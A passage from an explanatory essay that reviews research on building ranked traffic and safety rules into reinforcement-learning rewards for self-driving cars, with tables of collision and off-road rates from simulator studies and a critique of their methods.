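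Skalse and colleagues describe the second result as failing gracefully, since the agents improved on the lower aim when the higher one was too hard. This would be the wrong way for a real car to fail, because an agent that cannot tell dangerous actions from safe ones should slow down or hand over control rather than concentrate on arriving. Strict priority alone does not produce that response, because it treats actions as tied when the agent cannot tell their risks apart, even if the only reason is that the agent has learned too little.

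### Rewards built from rulebooks

A simpler approach is to build the priorities into a single reward. *Adaptive Behavior Generation for Autonomous Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wolf, Kurzer and colleagues, 2018) ranks collisions above traffic rules and traffic rules above driving style. At each step, the agent receives only the reward for the highest rank that applies, so a car that crashes at the desired speed gets no credit for the speed. This fixes the order within a step, but the style rewards summed over a whole drive can still exceed the penalty for a collision.

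In *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions*, Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues (2024) trained agents on a problem very similar to the one with the van. An object blocks the car's lane on an 80-metre stretch in the CARLA simulator, and the car has to cross a solid line to get past, which German traffic law allows in such cases. They generated 1,000 of these scenarios and used 800 for training.

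Their reward has three rules. Avoiding collisions ranks above staying in the lane and staying on the road, which share a rank. The penalty for breaking either of the lower two rules is proportional to the distance the car travels while breaking it. When the car approaches an obstacle, the program multiplies both these penalties by 0.1 and leaves the collision penalty unchanged. This is a written exception like those described earlier, but it reduces the penalties instead of removing them.

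Suppose the penalty for driving in the wrong lane is normally 1 point per metre, and passing the obstacle takes 20 metres. The car then loses 20 points without the exception and 2 with it. It earns 60 points for reaching the end of the stretch in its own lane, so passing scores higher than waiting in both cases. On these figures, the exception would not change which policy is best, but it would make the manoeuvre easier for an agent early in training to discover.

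Bogdoll and colleagues trained each agent for 40,000 steps, adding the obstacles after the first 3,000 steps of ordinary driving. The exception alone had no clear effect on an agent that steered and accelerated directly. Letting the agent choose among smooth trajectories helped a great deal, and adding the exception improved the results further. In most of the remaining failures, the car returned to its own lane too early. Bogdoll and colleagues report learning curves for distance travelled and success in finishing. Neither measure counts collisions separately, so the curves do not show whether the agent still ranked the collision rule first.

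The exception is also broader than the law allows. It penalises leaving the road no more than crossing the line, although a blocked lane does not entitle a driver to use the pavement. It depends on the obstacle alone, so only the collision penalty discourages the car from pulling out in front of oncoming traffic. The program gets the obstacle's location from the simulator, while a real car would have to recognise the obstacle itself.

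*Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) also bases the structure of its reward on rulebooks. Progress and a new measure of risk share a level with weight 1, driving style has weight 0.25 and comfort has weight 0.0625. Breaking a traffic rule subtracts 1 point per step. The researchers warn that an agent may learn to stay still forever if progress is ranked last, as it often is in rulebooks.

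Events that end a drive have much larger rewards or penalties. Arriving earns up to 50 points. A collision loses between 25 and 50 points, depending on the car's speed, and leaving the road always loses 50. Driving onto an empty verge therefore has a larger penalty than hitting another vehicle at half the top speed, which loses 37.5 points. At a given speed, the penalty is the same for hitting a vehicle or a static obstacle.

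The measure of risk penalises the car for getting too close to something, even if no collision follows. The penalty is 1 at the point of contact and falls steeply with distance. One part uses fixed clearances, such as two metres to the front. With one metre to spare behind another vehicle this part is about 0.78, and with two metres it is about 0.06. The other part uses the distance the car would need to stop in the worst case:

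r = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

Here v is the car's speed and u is the speed of the vehicle ahead. The formula assumes that the car accelerates at rate a for a reaction time ρ and then brakes gently at rate b, while the vehicle ahead brakes at its maximum rate B. With the published settings and the car travelling at 4 metres per second, r is about 4.7 metres behind a vehicle moving at the same speed and about 5.7 metres behind a stationary van. Such a measure penalises narrow gaps, which EthicAR's risk estimate scored as zero.

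The researchers tested the trained agents at three simulated junctions that had no traffic lights and were not used in training. The table compares the full reward with the same reward without the risk measure. Traffic density is the number of vehicles and obstacles as a share of the maximum.

| Traffic density | Collisions, no risk measure | Collisions, full reward | Off road, no risk measure | Off road, full reward |
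|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.5% | 19.6% | 0.2% | 7.3% |
| 0.75 | 53.9% | 30.5% | 0.1% | 8.9% |
| 1.0 | 62.7% | 38.8% | 0.0% | 12.8% |

The risk measure cut collisions by an average of 21 percentage points, or about 42 per cent in relative terms. The paper's summary misstates the fall as 21 per cent. Just under half of the reduction was offset by more cars leaving the road, the event with the largest penalty. A strict priority for staying on the road would rule out this trade, but a weighted sum can allow it because fewer drives fail overall. At the highest density, the share of drives that ended in a collision or off the road fell from 62.7 to 51.6 per cent.

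The paper begins with a car that drives into an obstacle because the penalties for waiting add up. The new reward may not fully solve this problem. Running out of time carries no penalty, but a stationary car loses 0.125 points per step for being below the desired speed. Without discounting, a car loses as many points by waiting 200 steps as it does in a very slow collision. In the tests, at most 1 per cent of drives ran out of time, so the agents rarely had to wait that long.

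### Keeping the order inside the learning process

Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026) later combined a rulebook's priorities with separate values for each aim. Their paper, *Beyond Scalar Rewards: Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Preordered Objectives*, is different from the theoretical paper by Shakerinava and colleagues with the same main title. It ranks safety (avoiding collisions and staying on the road) first, then risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort.

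The Pr-IQN agent extends implicit quantile networks (IQN), a method that predicts a range of possible returns for each action instead of a single average. A *quantile* marks a position in that range, so the 10 per cent quantile is the return that the agent would fall short of one time in ten. One network processes the camera image and laser measurements, and a separate output for each aim predicts the quantiles.

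To compare actions on one aim, the program rescales the predictions and builds an ideal profile from the best value that any action achieves at each quantile. An action's score is the negative of its average distance from this profile. One action beats another if its score is higher by more than a tolerance ε; otherwise they tie. In this invented example for the safety aim, the returns are not rescaled.

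| Action | Unlucky | Typical | Lucky | Distance from ideal | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | −0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Creep forward | −0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Drive on | −1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.4 |

With a tolerance of 0.2, waiting beats driving on but ties with creeping forward, so the program removes only driving on. With a tolerance of 0.4, all three actions remain. For each pair of remaining actions that is still tied, the program then compares the two on the next aim. At least one action always remains, and the car chooses at random among those left at the end.

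Pr-IQN can apply the same filter during training. An agent estimates the value of an action partly from the best action it could take next. Most earlier methods with several aims choose that next action separately for each aim, so the estimate for progress may be based on the car forcing its way through a gap. Pr-IQN chooses only from next actions that pass the filter, so its estimate for progress is based on the car keeping its priorities.

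As printed, the method compares average returns after rescaling, although the researchers present it as using the whole distribution of returns. The ideal profile is never below any action's own values, so an action's distance from it is the ideal profile's average minus the action's average. The ideal profile's average cancels when the program compares two actions, as the last two columns of the example illustrate. This is not a defect, since strict priority also compares expected values, but a rare, terrible outcome influences the choice only through the average.

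The tests used junctions without traffic lights in CARLA, again with three layouts the agents had not seen in training. The researchers trained every agent with three random seeds and tested each resulting policy three times. These are the results at the highest traffic density.

| Agent | Collisions | Off road | Arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 53.8% | 2.6% | 43.4% |
| Weighted sum, larger network | 48.5% | 1.5% | 49.8% |
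| One value per aim, then averaged | 60.4% | 0.4% | 39.1% |
| Order in training and driving, ε = 0.4 | 51.2% | 3.2% | 45.5% |
| Order in training and driving, ε = 0.2 | 35.3% | 0.7% | 63.7% |
| Order only in driving, ε = 0.2 | 33.5% | 1.3% | 61.2% |

With the order enforced throughout and the smaller tolerance, collisions fell by about a third compared with the weighted sum. Neither a larger network nor separate values reduced collisions as much, so the filter itself probably caused the drop. But the experiment used only three seeds, and the weighted-sum agent's collision rate had a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. That agent also used only one set of weights, taken from the 2025 paper, and better weights might have narrowed the gap.

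The tolerance matters as much as the order. With a tolerance of 0.4, the same method had almost as many collisions as the weighted sum. The tolerance is a distance on the rescaled estimates, so a designer cannot tell from it how much extra crash risk the car will accept. Abouelazm and colleagues (2026) argue that with no tolerance, the car might give up a lot of progress for a negligible gain in clearance and end up not moving. The argument about strict priority and parked cars makes this plausible, but they report no experiment with a tolerance below 0.2.

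Applying the order only when driving led to slightly fewer collisions than also applying it in training, at all three traffic densities, even when cars that left the road are counted. The driving-only version was therefore marginally better by the agent's own first priority, but the researchers prefer the other version, which arrived more often at the two higher densities. The driving-only version may have hesitated more, which could explain both results. At the highest density, about 4 per cent of its drives ended without an arrival, a collision or an exit from the road, compared with 0.3 per cent for the other version. These cars presumably ran out of time while waiting, which would have kept the collision count down.

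The researchers also tried comparing only the worst part of each distribution, a measure known as conditional value at risk. Collisions rose to 73.8 per cent at the highest density, against 51.2 per cent for the ordinary comparison with the same tolerance. They attribute the poor result to the information lost by using a single statistic. But their own comparison also reduces to a single statistic, an average, so noise is a more likely cause. The worst outcomes are the rarest in the training data, so the agent's estimates of them are probably the least reliable.

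They also tested a partial order that left risk and lane keeping unranked against each other. At the highest density, the collision rate was 34.3 per cent when the order was used in training, but 45.3 per cent when it was used only during driving. Leaving pairs of aims unranked, as rulebooks allow, may therefore make it more important to train the agent with the order.

Even the best of these agents crashed on about a third of drives in dense traffic. The experiment also cannot show whether an agent puts life above property, because the top aim is to avoid both collisions of any kind and leaving the road. Hitting an occupied vehicle, hitting an obstacle and stopping on a verge all violate that aim.

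### Testing life against property

Testing that ranking requires situations in which the agent can reduce harm to people only by causing more damage to property. Vakili and colleagues come close to such a test with an agent whose objective has separate terms for injury and damage, but their paper gives no collision counts.

Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, studied crashes that braking cannot prevent, where the agent can keep its course, swerve left or swerve right. Most of its reward came from a model of human judgement. Two raters compared pairs of outcomes, and the researchers fitted a reward R so that the chance of a rater preferring outcome A to outcome B is

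P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

The agent then chose the action with the fewest casualties in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5 per cent), when random choice would give about 13. Always swerving left would minimise casualties in half of the full set of 200. Mbrice and colleagues conclude that their raters preferred self-sacrifice or inaction to redirecting harm, and that the agent learned this preference. The result is weak evidence about human morality, as the researchers partly acknowledge by limiting their claims to these two raters. It is a clearer warning about learned rewards, because a designer who wanted to minimise casualties would have trained an agent that mostly did something else. The scenarios involve only choices between harming different people, not damage to property.

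Developers have published some of their priorities, such as nuTonomy's order of rules and Tesla's conditions for a rolling stop, but neither is a reward that a company used to train a policy. Even a published reward would show only what the designer intended.

A more direct test would use the agent's behaviour to measure how heavily it weighs one harm against another. Suppose the objective deducts 2,000 points for scraping a parked car and 1 million for hitting a pedestrian. The tester puts the agent in a simulated street where it must either scrape the car or accept a chance p of hitting a pedestrian, and raises p from zero. An agent that has learned its objective should start to scrape the car when p reaches 0.2 per cent. If it does so only at 5 per cent, it behaves as if hitting a pedestrian were 20 times as bad as scraping a car, when the designer intended 500 times. The tester needs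 the trained policy and a simulator, but does not need to know the reward.
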